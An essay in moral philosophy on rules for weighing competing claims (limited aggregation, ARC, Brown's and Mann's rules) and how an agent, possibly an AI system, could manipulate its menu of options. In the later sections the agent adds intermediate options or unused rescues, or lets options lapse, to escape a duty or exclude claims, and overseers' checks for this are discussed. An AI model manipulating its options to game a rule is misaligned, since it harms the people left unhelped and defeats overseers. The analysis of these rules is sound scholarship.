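# How agents that make their own options can manipulate rules for weighing people's claims

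## Claims, menus and why some rules protect individuals from the many

Many decisions help some people and leave others without help. A health authority with a fixed budget may have to choose between two treatments, and a rescuer with one boat may be able to reach only one group of swimmers. In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up what is at stake for different people to settle such cases. Utilitarians aggregate without limit. They count every gain and loss in anybody's well-being and choose the option with the largest total, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss to one person, even death. Several philosophers have proposed rules under which many people with little at stake cannot outweigh one person with a great deal at stake. Under some of these rules, the verdict depends on which options the agent has, and the agent (a person, an institution or an AI system) often has some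 control over those options.

In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments under Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness, and recommended that capping teeth take precedence over treating terminal appendicitis. The public was outraged. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) says we would expect this outrage if people refuse to add up minor ailments against a death, while the philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes it simply to compassion for the people who would die. Dutch policy includes such a refusal. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), the Dutch Institute for Healthcare measures illness in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. People who lose less than a tenth of a unit per year to an illness have no claim on money that could pay for life-saving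 treatment instead.

### One grave loss against many small ones

The best-known example comes from T.M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). During a World Cup match, electrical equipment falls on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing the hand and causing extremely painful shocks. Freeing Jones would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and the injury will not get worse in that time. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. His reasoning is that each viewer would lose only fifteen minutes of football and nobody would experience the viewers' combined disappointment, while Jones would suffer an hour of agony if we waited.

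Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage on a blog and doubted that it matches commonly held convictions. A commenter had a better objection. Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, so our reaction may come from the difference between harms and benefits and have little to do with numbers. A second case, which Alastair Norcross introduced in 1997, avoids this problem by putting harms on both sides. In the version that Mann (2022) gives in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, the agent can save one person from a premature death or some number of people from mild headaches. It seems to Mann, and to most defenders of limits on aggregation, that the number of headaches makes no difference. Norcross disagrees, and Schönherr counts Norcross among those who hold that enough headaches outweigh a life. Other critics, including John Broome and Michael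 Huemer, argue that the intuitions behind the refusal to aggregate are unreliable.

Suppose the refusal is right. The simplest rule that respects it is to help whoever has the most at stake and ignore the numbers. A similar rule, leximin, picks the option in which the worst-off person is best off, breaking ties by the next worst-off, and so on. Under either rule, the agent saves the life rather than preventing the headaches. But both rules go much further. In another of Mann's cases, the agent can save one person from losing both legs, or save some number of people from losing an arm each. If a person without legs is worse off than a person without an arm, leximin requires the agent to save the legs even if a million people each lose an arm. This is hard to accept, because losing an arm is a disaster, and not so much smaller than losing both legs that the million could reasonably be expected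 to stand aside. Luptakova and Voorhoeve know of no policymakers who use leximin to set health priorities, which they attribute to such implications.

How many people combine the two judgements is less clear than philosophers tend to suggest. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a broadly representative British sample of 389 to weigh curing 100 people of a fatal disorder against curing people of paraplegia, and then against curing people of a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. For the nail disease, 71% of answers were that no number of cures would outweigh curing the 100, compared with 13% for paraplegia. This is the expected pattern, but only 33% of respondents gave a pair of answers that fitted limits on aggregation of the kind at issue here (25% on a stricter way of sorting the answers). Another 12% fitted leximin, 12% fitted unlimited adding, and 44% fitted none of these, mostly because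 they gave equal priority to 100 fatal cases and 100 cases of paraplegia. An earlier online survey that Voorhoeve reports found 64% support for limited aggregation among 532 respondents, but these were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. There is decent evidence that most people refuse to let trivial harms add up against a death and that few extend this refusal to grave harms. The evidence that most people hold a consistent view combining the two is weaker.

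### Claims, strength and relevance

Philosophers usually state these views in terms of claims. A claim is a person's moral call on the agent to choose an option that would leave that person better off than some alternative would. Someone who fares equally well whatever the agent does has no claim. Two claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy both. The menu is the set of options the agent is choosing from at a given moment, so a choice between options A and B has the menu {A, B}.

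The strength of a claim is how much the person stands to gain or lose, sometimes with extra weight if the person is badly off. Mann, following Campbell Brown, writes it as f(w₁) − f(w₂), where w₁ is the person's well-being if the agent helps, w₂ is their well-being if the agent does not, and f is a function that rises with well-being but rises more slowly the better off the person already is. If f is the square root, for instance, lifting someone from 0 to 25 satisfies a claim of strength 5, while lifting someone from 75 to 100 satisfies a claim of only about 1.3. An agent who wants no extra weight for the badly off sets f(w) = w, and both claims then have strength 25. (With more than two options a person may have several possible levels of well-being, and it becomes a matter of dispute which of them to measure from.)

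A claim's strength depends on both the size of the gain and the person's starting point, so the worst-off person does not always have the strongest claim. A large gain to someone moderately well off can give them a stronger claim than a tiny gain gives someone in a terrible state. In such a case, leximin favours the tiny gain, while a rule of always satisfying the strongest claim favours the large one.

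Limited aggregation is the view that weaker claims may be added up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Brown (2020), in *Is close enough good enough?*, calls it the Close Enough View; Mann and others call it the Relevance View. The second name goes back to Scanlon, who wrote of a lesser harm that is still "serious enough to be morally 'relevant'" to a greater one (quoted in Tomlin 2017, *On Limited Aggregation*). A relevant claim is one strong enough, compared with a competing claim, to be counted against it. Mann stresses that an irrelevant claim has no weight against the stronger claim, whereas a reason that is outweighed still has some. A headache has no weight against a death, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death.

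Relevance in this sense is a relation between claims, so a headache that counts for nothing against a death may count against the loss of a finger. Some philosophers, such as Roger Crisp, instead set a fixed level of well-being and give any improvement below it absolute priority over any improvement above it. Their views also limit aggregation, but whether a headache counts does not depend in the same way on the agent's other options. The relational version matches intuitions about particular pairs of cases more closely, and it is the version an agent might exploit by changing its options.

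### Voorhoeve's rule for two options

The most discussed precise version of limited aggregation is what Voorhoeve (2014) calls Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC) in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. When there are two options, an agent following ARC identifies everyone whose well-being is at stake and determines the strength of each claim. It compares each claim with its strongest competing claim and discards it if it is too weak by comparison. It then adds up the strengths of the remaining claims on each side and chooses the option with the larger sum.

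Tomlin points out that "the strongest competing claim" must be interpreted carefully when one option would help people with very different amounts at stake. If the agent can save someone with a mild impairment only along with a dying person, the two are on the same side and their claims do not compete. This report uses Mann's reading, which compares a claim only with claims on the other side. The choice of reading makes no difference when everyone on a side has the same claim.

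Voorhoeve needs a reason for distinguishing relevant from irrelevant claims, beyond the fact that doing so gives the answers people want. Voorhoeve starts from two ways of treating people as equals, both taken from Thomas Nagel. On the first, everyone's well-being has the same value, so two claims of a given strength matter twice as much as one, and the agent should satisfy the greatest total strength of claims. On the second, each person has a separate life to lead, so the agent should compare each person's claim with each competing claim, one pair at a time. From an impartial standpoint, the stronger claim in each pair takes priority.

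But one can also ask whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put their own claim first. Morality allows people some partiality towards themselves. Suppose you are about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and your own money will pay for only one cure. It would be admirable to save the stranger, but Voorhoeve thinks you do no wrong in saving yourself. If all you face is a headache, you may not put yourself first. Voorhoeve therefore counts a claim as relevant only if one can sympathise with the person's wish to press it against the strongest competing claim, in the sense that it would be permissible for them to do so. A claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant when someone else faces death, but a claim to avoid a headache is not. The agent then adds up the strengths of the relevant claims in the ordinary way.

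John Halstead has objected that this is an ad hoc set of adjustments to two incompatible approaches that happens to deliver the popular verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that moral theorists always work back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, and that the line has an independent basis in what people may do for themselves. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since the permission to save one's own legs at the cost of a stranger's life is a familiar part of common-sense morality and was not devised to handle cases about headaches. But it is less persuasive to someone who doubts that claims should ever be compared one to one. That I may not put my headache before your life does not show that a million headaches together count for nothing, unless one already gives the one-to-one comparison some authority. Voorhoeve accepts that the test of sympathy assumes the merits of the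 non-aggregative approach and is not meant to prove them.

Other defenders of limited aggregation give different reasons for ignoring weak claims. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) mentions Frances Kamm's idea that it would be disrespectful to a dying person to consider someone else's lost finger, and Victor Tadros's idea that a claim against death prevents the lesser claim from grounding a duty.

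### Three options, taken two at a time

Mann's main example adds an option of middling seriousness to the choice between one life and many headaches. With illustrative numbers for the strengths of the claims, it runs:

- Option A saves one person from death, a claim of strength 100.
- Option B saves 100 people from serious injury, each with a claim of strength 10.
- Option C spares 1,000,000 people a headache, each with a claim of strength 0.1.

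The three groups do not overlap. The options and group sizes are Mann's. Mann assumes which claims are relevant to which, and that 100 serious injuries outweigh one death and 1,000 headaches outweigh one serious injury. Mann gives no numerical strengths, but 100 for a death, 10 for a serious injury and 0.1 for a headache fit these assumptions. Mann also leaves open how close in strength two claims must be for the weaker to count. Here, a claim counts as relevant if its strength is at least 0.005 times the stronger claim's. Nothing in the literature singles out this figure, but any threshold above 0.001 and no higher than 0.01 gives the same verdicts.

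| Menu | Weaker claim ÷ stronger claim | Sums of relevant claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, relevant | A: 100; B: 1,000 | B over A |
| {B, C} | 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01, relevant | B: 1,000; C: 100,000 | C over B |
| {A, C} | 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001, irrelevant | A: 100; C: 0 | A over C |

Each verdict looks reasonable on its own. Many people would say that a hundred serious injuries are worse than one death. There are enough headaches to outweigh the injuries, but the headaches cannot outweigh the death. Together, however, the verdicts form a cycle, so no option beats or ties with both of the others. Neither of the simpler rules produces a cycle. Unlimited adding ranks C first, then B, then A. Leximin gives the reverse order, provided death leaves a person worse off than a serious injury, and a serious injury worse off than a headache.

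Defenders of limited aggregation disagree about what the agent should do when A, B and C are all available. But even an agent that never faces more than two options at once raises a difficulty. The cases in this literature nearly all begin by listing what the agent can do, and the rules take that list as given. Real agents look for other options. One reader of Bertram's post about Jones, for example, remarked that half-time usually lasts about fifteen minutes. A health authority can commission a new treatment or let the contract for an old one lapse, and so determine which claims will compete when it later has to choose.

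Suppose an agent has A and B on its menu. Under Voorhoeve's rule, it should choose B. Before acting on that choice, it lets A lapse, which seems harmless because it was not going to choose A anyway. It then finds a way to bring about C. The menu is now {B, C}, and under the rule the agent should choose C. It does so, curing a million headaches while a person it could have saved dies. The agent has followed the rule at each choice but has ended up with C instead of A, which the rule forbids when the menu is {A, C}.

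## Working out what a rule says with three or more options

The agent that ended up curing headaches never had all three options at once. Suppose it can now save the life (A), prevent the serious injuries (B) or cure the headaches (C). The pairwise verdicts form a cycle, so each option loses to one of the others. Voorhoeve's rule for two options does not determine which of the three the agent may choose, and philosophers have proposed several rules that would. These rules give the same verdicts on every pair drawn from A, B and C, but different verdicts on what the agent may do when it has all three.

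### Discarding weak claims across the whole menu

Under Voorhoeve's own extension, which Mann calls Global ARC, the agent discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim anywhere on the menu. The agent then chooses the option with the largest sum of remaining claims.

When the options are {A, B, C}, the claim against death counts, and so do the injury claims, because they are relevant to it. The million headache claims would count if they competed only with injury claims, but their strongest competitor is now the claim against death, so none of them counts. The sums are 100 for A, 1,000 for B and 0 for C, so the agent should choose B.

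Mann thinks this is the right answer, and most people who find limited aggregation attractive would probably agree. Oddly, though, A's presence disqualifies the headaches even though the agent is not going to choose A. If A were not an option, C would win.

In another of Mann's cases this effect is harder to accept. Keep A, and replace the other two options with these:

- Option B′ saves 1,000 people from serious injury.
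- Option C′ saves 999 people from serious injury and spares 1,000,000 people a headache.

C′ beats each of the other options in a pairwise comparison. Its 999 injury claims outweigh the death by 9,990 to 100 even without the headaches, and against B′ the headaches easily make up for the one missing injury. Under Global ARC, however, the headaches don't count because the claim against death is present, so B′ wins by 10,000 to 9,990. A million people then keep their headaches because of a death that the agent would not prevent under either B′ or C′.

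Voorhoeve has defended the global standard as a way of respecting the person with the most at stake. On this view, the agent need not save the dying person, but it must not satisfy irrelevant claims instead. Mann replies that respect may require only that the agent give headaches no weight against the dying person's claim, which it can do while still counting them when comparing B′ with C′. Mann's reading seems more natural, because if someone asked on the dying person's behalf why the agent had chosen C′, it could point to the 999 injuries and would not need to mention headaches.

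### Comparing options only in pairs

Mann concludes that a claim is relevant or irrelevant only in a comparison of two options, a view called pairwise relevance. The headaches give the agent a reason to choose C′ over B′ but no reason to choose it over A, and they are neither relevant nor irrelevant to the menu as a whole. If some option beats or ties with every other, the agent chooses it, which is how C′ wins in the case above. A cycle contains no such option, so the agent needs a further rule.

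Brown proposes the transitive closure rule. It starts from the relation "at least as good a choice as" and adds just enough comparisons to make it transitive, so that whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. The agent may then choose any option that is at least as good as all the others under the enlarged relation. In {A, B, C}, C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, so the rule adds that C is at least as good as A. A was already at least as good as C, so the two now tie. A and B tie for the same reason, as do B and C, so the agent may choose any of the three.

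Mann reports two arguments that Brown gives for the rule. The first is that each option in the cycle beats one rival and loses to another, so the options seem morally on a par. The second relies on expansion consistency, the condition that if an option is permissible, so is any option on the menu that is at least as good in a direct comparison. Within a cycle, this means that if any option is permissible, all of them are. For example, if the agent may choose B, it may choose C, and if it may choose C, it may choose A.

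The drawback is that the agent is allowed to cure headaches while someone it could have saved dies. Mann finds this just as wrong when B is available as when it is not. The objection looks decisive for anyone who accepted limited aggregation because of the choice between a life and headaches. It also applies to rules other than Brown's, because a rule that depends only on which option wins each pair can't distinguish between three options that each have one win and one loss.

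### Comparing the worst defeats

Mann's own rule, Maximin Partial Justification, also considers how badly each option loses. Mann compares this to a boxing championship in which each of three boxers has beaten one opponent and lost to another. If one of them lost by a knockout and the other two lost on points, the knockout seems to count more heavily against its victim. The rule has five steps:

1. If some option beats or ties with every other in pairs, choose it (or one of them, if there are several).
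2. Otherwise, find each group of options that no outside option beats and that contains no smaller group of the same kind. Set aside every option that belongs to no such group.
3. For each remaining option X, and each remaining option Y that beats it, add up the strengths of the claims under X that are relevant against Y. The sum is the partial justification for X relative to Y.
4. Find the smallest partial justification for each option.
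5. Choose the option whose smallest partial justification is greatest.

On {A, B, C}, every option loses to another, so step 1 does not settle the choice, and step 2 removes nothing. A loses to B, but the claim against death counts in that comparison, so A has a partial justification of 100. B loses to C, but its hundred injury claims all count against headaches, so its partial justification is 1,000. C loses to A, and its headache claims don't count in that comparison, so its partial justification is 0. Each option loses only once, so the agent compares these three figures and chooses B, which has the highest.

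These figures are based on the idea that an agent must justify rejecting the option that beats the one it chose. An agent that chooses B can justify rejecting C by pointing to a hundred serious injuries, but an agent that chooses C cannot justify rejecting A.

Mann shows that comparing margins of defeat, as one would with basketball scores, gives the wrong result, even though it might seem more natural. B beats A by 900 and C beats B by 99,000, while A beats C by only 100, because the headaches have no weight in that comparison. C therefore has the narrowest defeat and the largest victory, so a rule based on margins would favour curing the headaches.

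With more than three options, an option can have several defeats, and the choice of the smallest partial justification in step 4 starts to matter. Mann adds two options to the menu, B+, which saves 200 people from serious injury, and C+, which spares 2,000,000 people a headache. With the same strengths as before, the calculation is:

| Option | Loses to | Partial justifications | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
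| A | B, B+ | 100, 100 | 100 |
| B | B+, C, C+ | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B+ | C, C+ | 2,000, 2,000 | 2,000 |
| C | A, C+ | 0, 100,000 | 0 |
| C+ | A | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses B+. If it used the largest partial justification instead, it would choose C, because C's partial justification against C+ is 100,000. It would then cure a million headaches rather than two million, which makes no sense.

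Step 2 applies when the menu also contains an option outside the cycle. Suppose the agent could also spare one person a single headache. That option loses to all five others, so the agent sets it aside before comparing defeats.

The rule ranks options by a single number, so one could object that it brings back a global standard. Mann answers that each number still measures how an option fares against one particular rival. That seems right, and it explains why the rule selects C′ where Global ARC selects B′. But the number also depends on which rivals are present. B's figure of 1,000 matters only because A's presence prevents C from winning outright.

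### Cycles without adding up

It would be easy to blame these difficulties on adding claims together. But cycles also arise when nobody adds anything. Suppose three people would have the following levels of well-being under three options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

From X to Y, persons 1 and 2 each gain 1 and person 3 loses 2. From Y to Z, persons 1 and 3 each gain 1 and person 2 loses 2. From Z back to X, persons 2 and 3 each gain 1 and person 1 loses 2. If a loss of 2 to one person always outweighs gains of 1 to others, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. An agent can reach each verdict by looking for the largest individual loss. Leximin and unlimited adding avoid the cycle by treating the options as tied, since every option contains the same three levels and the same total.

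A claim of 1 is half as strong as a claim of 2, so most defenders of limited aggregation would count it as relevant. But the pattern also occurs with more people. In a case with 202 people and 202 options, the people have levels 0 to 201 under the first option, and each step to the next option moves everyone up one level except the person at the top, who falls to the bottom. Each step, including the one from the last option back to the first, gives 201 people a gain of 1 and one person a loss of 201. The ratio is just under 0.005, so the gains are irrelevant on the threshold used here. Each option therefore beats the next, and the last beats the first.

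Brown's idea of parity is most plausible in these cases, because the options differ only in who occupies which position, so an impartial agent has no reason to prefer one of them. Maximin Partial Justification gives the same result, since every option in the three-person case has a partial justification of 0 if gains of 1 never count against a loss of 2. The difficulty is that X is permissible when the options are {X, Y, Z} but stops being permissible if Y becomes unavailable, because Z beats X.

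### What moderate views have to give up

Moderate views hold that weaker claims can sometimes, but not always, add up to outweigh a stronger one. Brown concludes that such views must give up either contraction consistency or the guarantee that the agent always has a permissible option. Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called Alpha, requires that an option permissible on a menu stay permissible when other options are removed.

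Suppose that A is permissible in {A, B, C}. If we remove C, contraction consistency implies that A is still permissible in {A, B}, but a moderate view requires the agent to choose B there. The same problem arises if B is permissible and we remove A, because the agent must choose C from {B, C}. It also arises if C is permissible and we remove B, because the agent must choose A from {A, C}. So either no option in {A, B, C} is permissible or contraction consistency fails.

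This reasoning assumes that the three pairwise verdicts are strict requirements and that the agent could face each pair as a separate menu. It also assumes that something like a serious injury is close enough in strength to both a death and a headache. A stricter standard of closeness may rule out any single intermediate claim, but Mann points out that a longer chain would also work. If a claim had to be at least a fifth as strong as its competitor to count, strengths of 100, 20, 4, 0.8, 0.16 and 0.1 would form a chain. With ten times as many people at each step, each option would beat the one before it, but the death would still beat the headaches.

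A defender could deny that any finite chain connects the two ends. But then the scale would need a line, with nearly indistinguishable claims on either side, where no number of claims below it could outweigh one above it. Mann doubts this would still be a version of limited aggregation, since the view was supposed to let claims add up when they are close.

Giving up the guarantee of a permissible option is also unattractive. In a case with no permissible option, the agent would do wrong whatever it chose, through no fault of its own, and would have no guidance about which option to choose. Global ARC, the transitive closure rule and Maximin Partial Justification all keep the guarantee but violate contraction consistency. Liao and Lim list contraction consistency, along with transitivity and separability, among the principles of rational choice that Tomlin, Norcross and others accuse limited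 aggregation of violating.

### Whether removing an option changes the others

Voorhoeve replies that the breach is only apparent, because removing A changes the moral properties of C. An agent that chooses C is curing headaches when it could have saved a life only if A is available. So once A is removed, the agent is not really choosing among the same options as before.

Sen gave examples of reasonable choices that seem to breach contraction consistency. A polite guest who sees one apple left in a basket takes nothing, but takes that apple if there is a second one beside it. Another guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice. Offered two slices, this guest chooses the smaller, but switches to the other if the host adds a third slice that is larger still. Taking the last apple is rude but taking one of two is not, so a description of the options that left out this difference would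 omit what the first guest cares about.

Brown doubts that competing claims are like etiquette in this respect, and the two do seem to differ. In the apple case, the second apple removes the only objection to taking the first. In the headache case, the presence of A gives the agent an objection to choosing C over A. It is less clear why it should also count against choosing C over B, since the dying person dies under both B and C, and the injured people and the headache sufferers have as much at stake as before. Voorhoeve also needs the premise that respect for the dying person excludes the headaches from the whole decision, and Mann disputes that premise.

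Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, traces the method of redescribing options to the philosopher John Broome and argues that it does not solve the problems cyclic choice creates for Voorhoeve. The method does achieve formal consistency. If "curing headaches when no life is at stake" and "curing headaches when a life is at stake" count as two different options, then a ranking with the first at the top, followed by B, then A, then the second, reproduces every verdict of Global ARC on the menus drawn from A, B and C. But describing options finely enough can make almost any pattern of choice consistent, so the defender still has to show that the new descriptions mark a difference that matters. The method also does not deal with an agent that can get rid of A, since on this ranking removing A makes the top option available.

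### The people with the weakest claims

Voorhoeve's rationale for two options faces another difficulty when there are three. In a choice between saving one life and curing many headaches, someone with a headache is not permitted to put their own claim before the dying person's, so we can expect them to withdraw it. Privitera points out that this expectation depends on what the agent does if they withdraw. When the options are {A, B, C}, the agent then chooses B, which helps the people with serious injuries instead of the dying person. The claims of the seriously injured have no such priority over the headaches, so the headache sufferers can reasonably ask why they should withdraw because of someone B does not help.

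Van Gils, in a thesis on Scanlon's moral theory, finds no satisfactory answer to this objection and recommends conceding that Voorhoeve's account applies only to choices between two groups. That would be a large concession, because a health authority normally has far more than two programmes to choose from, and a rule that covers only pairs leaves the agent free to decide which pairs it faces and in what order. The appeal to respect is a possible alternative, because it does not depend on the headache sufferers' willingness to withdraw. But it loses the link with what people may do for themselves, and that link was the main independent support for Voorhoeve's line between relevant and irrelevant claims.

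Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, tries to keep both ideas. He still uses permissible partiality to decide which claims are relevant to which, but adds a principle of respect that makes it wrong to fail to save a person with a strong claim for the sake of people whose claims are irrelevant to it. Under the resulting rule, the agent first balances opposing claims that are relevant to each other, starting with the strongest, and any claims left over determine whom to save. But a person with a strong claim can veto counting any type of claim that is irrelevant to theirs, if counting it would prevent their rescue.

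In Steuwer's examples, ten moderate impairments balance one severe impairment and ten mild ones balance one moderate one, but mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Effect of counting mild impairments | Veto | Save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 severe, 1 moderate | 10 moderate, 11 mild | Group 2 would win | Yes | Group 1 |
| 1 severe, 11 mild | 11 moderate | Group 1 wins | No, they help the person with the severe impairment | Group 1 |
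| 1 severe, 11 mild | 11 moderate, 2 mild | Group 2 wins by one mild claim | No, Group 2 would win without them | Group 2 |

The veto matters most in a case that Steuwer adapts from Joe Horton. The agent should save one person from a severe impairment rather than 1,000 people from mild ones. Eleven people facing moderate impairments then join each group. Without a veto, ten of the moderate claims in the second group balance the severe claim, and the eleventh balances a moderate claim in the first group. That leaves ten moderate claims in the first group, which the 1,000 mild claims outweigh. The veto prevents these equal additions from changing which group the agent should save.

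Even with two groups, a balancing rule must specify the order in which claims are matched. Van Gils describes a similar matching procedure, without a veto, in which an agent can balance a claim with either two fairly strong claims or four weaker ones. If it uses the stronger claims, the weaker ones remain, and twenty very weak claims on the other side outweigh them. If it uses the weaker claims, the stronger ones remain, and the very weak claims are irrelevant to them. An agent free to choose the order could therefore choose who gets help.

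Steuwer's worked cases all have two groups, and the veto is hard to apply to {A, B, C}. If the agent ignored the headaches, it would choose B, and the dying person would die anyway. By the reasoning in the last row of the table, that person then has no veto, so the headaches count when comparing B and C, and the cycle returns. This is Privitera's point from the dying person's perspective.

One could instead appeal directly to the principle of respect. It seems to forbid C, because the agent would be leaving someone to die to spare others headaches. With C excluded, B beats A. This gives the same answer as Global ARC and depends on A's presence in the same way. Steuwer would probably not object to this dependence, since on Steuwer's view the available options affect what the agent can say to the people it does not save.

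### A check for menu dependence

One can test a rule for menu dependence without settling which of these views is right. Suppose a rule ranks all possible options in one fixed order, without ties, and the agent always takes the highest one available. If the agent gains an option that ranks above its previous choice, it switches to the new option. Otherwise it keeps its previous choice, so it never switches to a different old option. If the agent loses an option it was not going to choose, its choice stays the same because the highest option is still available.

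This gives a check in two parts. Add an option, and see whether the choice either stays the same or moves to the addition. Remove an unchosen option, and see whether the choice stays the same. A breach of either part shows that the rule is menu-dependent. Global ARC and Maximin Partial Justification give the same results on the menus drawn from A, B and C:

| Menu | Choice | Change | New choice | Result |
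|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | B | Add C | B | Consistent with a fixed ranking |
| {A, C} | A | Add B | B | Consistent with a fixed ranking |
| {B, C} | C | Add A | B | Breach |
| {A, B, C} | B | Remove C | B | Consistent with a fixed ranking |
| {A, B, C} | B | Remove A | C | Breach |

Someone who tried only the first two additions would have found no problem, so a check needs to vary which option is added last. The two rules also differ when A, B′ and C′ are available. Under Global ARC, removing A changes the choice from B′ to C′, while Maximin Partial Justification selects C′ both before and after the removal. If a rule always selects exactly one option and passes the removal test on every possible menu, its choices follow a fixed ranking. The option it selects from any three must also be selected when paired with either of the others, so its pairwise choices cannot form a cycle.

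When a rule permits several options at once, as the transitive closure rule does, an agent may switch between them even though the rule's verdict hasn't changed. The test is therefore whether an option stops being permissible when another is removed. Under Brown's rule, A is permissible on {A, B, C} but impermissible on {A, B}, so the rule fails.

The check can detect a breach only if the description of each option covers what the agent does and how well off each person ends up, but leaves out what else was available. Voorhoeve's finer descriptions make C with A available and C without A different options, so the last row of the table no longer shows a breach. But the agent still cures headaches once A is unavailable, and would not have done so while A was available.

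## Finding which added or removed options change the verdict

An overseer who wants to know whether an agent could exploit a rule can use the rule's definition to narrow the search considerably. From the definition, the overseer can work out how strong the claims under an added option would have to be, how many people the option would have to help, and which removals would make a difference. Testing every possible addition and removal is impossible, because there is no limit to the options an agent might add.

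As before, a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid a serious injury 10, and a claim to avoid a headache 0.1. A claim counts against a stronger one if it is at least 0.005 times as strong. Suppose also that each option helps different people, so adding or removing one option doesn't change the strength of any other claim.

### Adding an intermediate option

Suppose the agent can save one person from death (A) or cure a million headaches (C). Global ARC, Brown's transitive closure rule and Maximin Partial Justification all require it to save the life. The agent then makes it possible to also prevent a hundred serious injuries (B). Under the transitive closure rule, it may now choose any of the three, because C beats B and B beats A. It can cure the headaches and let the person die, without preventing any injuries. If B becomes impossible before the agent acts, the menu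 is {A, C} again and the agent must save the life.

The dying person loses the protection that made limited aggregation attractive, which is that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. The hundred people facing injury gain nothing, although the agent could not have escaped its duty without them. The added option strengthens Mann's objection to Brown's rule, because the agent starts with a clear duty to save a life and escapes it by finding more good it could do.

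B does not need to be designed very precisely. The limits are a derivation from Brown's definition. Let B help *n* people, each with a claim of strength *s*. For C to become permissible:

- *s* must be at least 0.5, so that the claims under B count against the death.
- *s* must be no more than 20, so that the headaches count against the claims under B.
- *n* × *s* must lie between 100 and 100,000, so that B at least ties with A, and C at least ties with B.

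With serious injuries, B changes the verdict for any number of people from 10 to 10,000. If the claims under B are weaker than 0.5, A beats both other options and the agent must still save the life. If they are stronger than 20, C loses to both and stays impermissible.

A stricter standard of relevance makes the agent's task harder but not impossible. A death is a thousand times as strong a claim as a headache, and a single intermediate option can divide that gap into two small enough steps only if the threshold is no higher than about 0.032, the square root of one thousandth. Two intermediate options are enough for thresholds up to 0.1, and a threshold of 0.2 requires four. An overseer would probably find four conveniently spaced options more suspicious than one, so a strict threshold may have some practical value. But a health authority or a large charity could easily have four such programmes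 without anyone planning it.

### Why two of the rules keep the headaches out

The same addition has a different effect under Global ARC and Maximin Partial Justification. Both require the agent to choose B once it is available, so the agent cannot cure headaches instead. As long as A stays on the menu, no set of additions would make C permissible under either rule.

For Maximin Partial Justification, this can be derived from Mann's five steps. Suppose the agent adds any number of options to {A, C}. If one option beats or ties with every other, the agent chooses it, and it can't be C, because A beats C. If there is no such option, the agent keeps only the options in groups that no outside option beats. This may eliminate C. If it doesn't, A must also remain, because A beats C and so must belong to C's group. C then has a partial justification of 0 against A, because headaches don't count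 against a death, so its score is 0.

We still need to show that some other option scores more than 0. The surviving option with the strongest single claim does. That claim counts in every comparison because no competing claim is stronger, so the option's partial justification is never less than the claim's strength. That strength is at least 100, since A is among the survivors. This option therefore scores higher than C, and the agent may not choose C.

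The argument also shows that when the rule has to resolve a cycle that includes A, the winning option must contain relevant claims worth at least 100 against each surviving option that beats it. The agent can therefore always point to stakes at least as great as the one life.

Global ARC blocks the headaches more simply, because the agent judges each claim by its strongest competitor on the whole menu. Adding options can only give a claim stronger competitors, so once the death has excluded the headaches, no addition can bring them back. The strongest claim on the menu always counts, so at least one option has a total above 0, and C does not. But the agent can still use additions to exclude claims.

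### Adding a rescue that the agent will not carry out

In Mann's counterexample to Global ARC, the option of saving a dying person is available from the start. The example shows more about manipulation if that option is added last. In this version, the agent begins with only B′ and C′. All the claims count, and the agent must choose C′. It then gains the ability to save one dying person instead.

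| Option | Total of relevant claims before the addition | Total after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| B′: 1,000 injuries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C′: 999 injuries and 1,000,000 headaches | 109,990 | 9,990 |
| A: one death | not available | 100 |

The agent must now choose B′. The added rescue is far from being chosen, but adding it stops the headache claims from counting anywhere on the menu.

How strong does the added claim have to be? It must exceed 20, because a headache still counts against a claim of exactly 20. It can be no stronger than 2,000, because beyond that point the injuries stop counting too. This range is a derivation from Voorhoeve's definition:

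| Strength of the one added claim | Claims that still count | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | All of them | C′ |
| Above 20, up to 2,000 | Injuries and the added claim | B′ |
| Above 2,000 | Only the added claim | The new option |

The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom because a serious injury gives someone a claim a hundred times as strong as a headache does. A death falls well inside the range, and so does anything a little more than twice as bad as a serious injury. The added option could also be a rescue of up to 99 dying people, and the agent would still have to choose B′, since their claims would total 9,900.

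The headache sufferers lose, even though limited aggregation was supposed to let their claims add up against claims of comparable seriousness, such as serious injuries. Excluding their claims was meant to respect the person with most at stake, but that person gains nothing from it here. An agent that wanted to choose B′ would only need to keep a life-saving option open and never use it.

How dangerous manipulation is depends on the threshold. A strict threshold makes it harder to bring in the headaches, but it also lets an agent exclude much graver claims by adding a rescue it won't carry out. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. The agent can save ten people from losing a hand, each with a claim of strength 30, or save nine such people and also prevent a hundred serious injuries, each with a claim of strength 10. The injuries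 count against the lost hands, so the second option wins by 1,270 to 300. If the agent adds the option of rescuing one dying person, whose claim has strength 100, the injuries are too weak to count. The first option now wins by 300 to 270, and a hundred people suffer serious injuries so that one more person keeps a hand.

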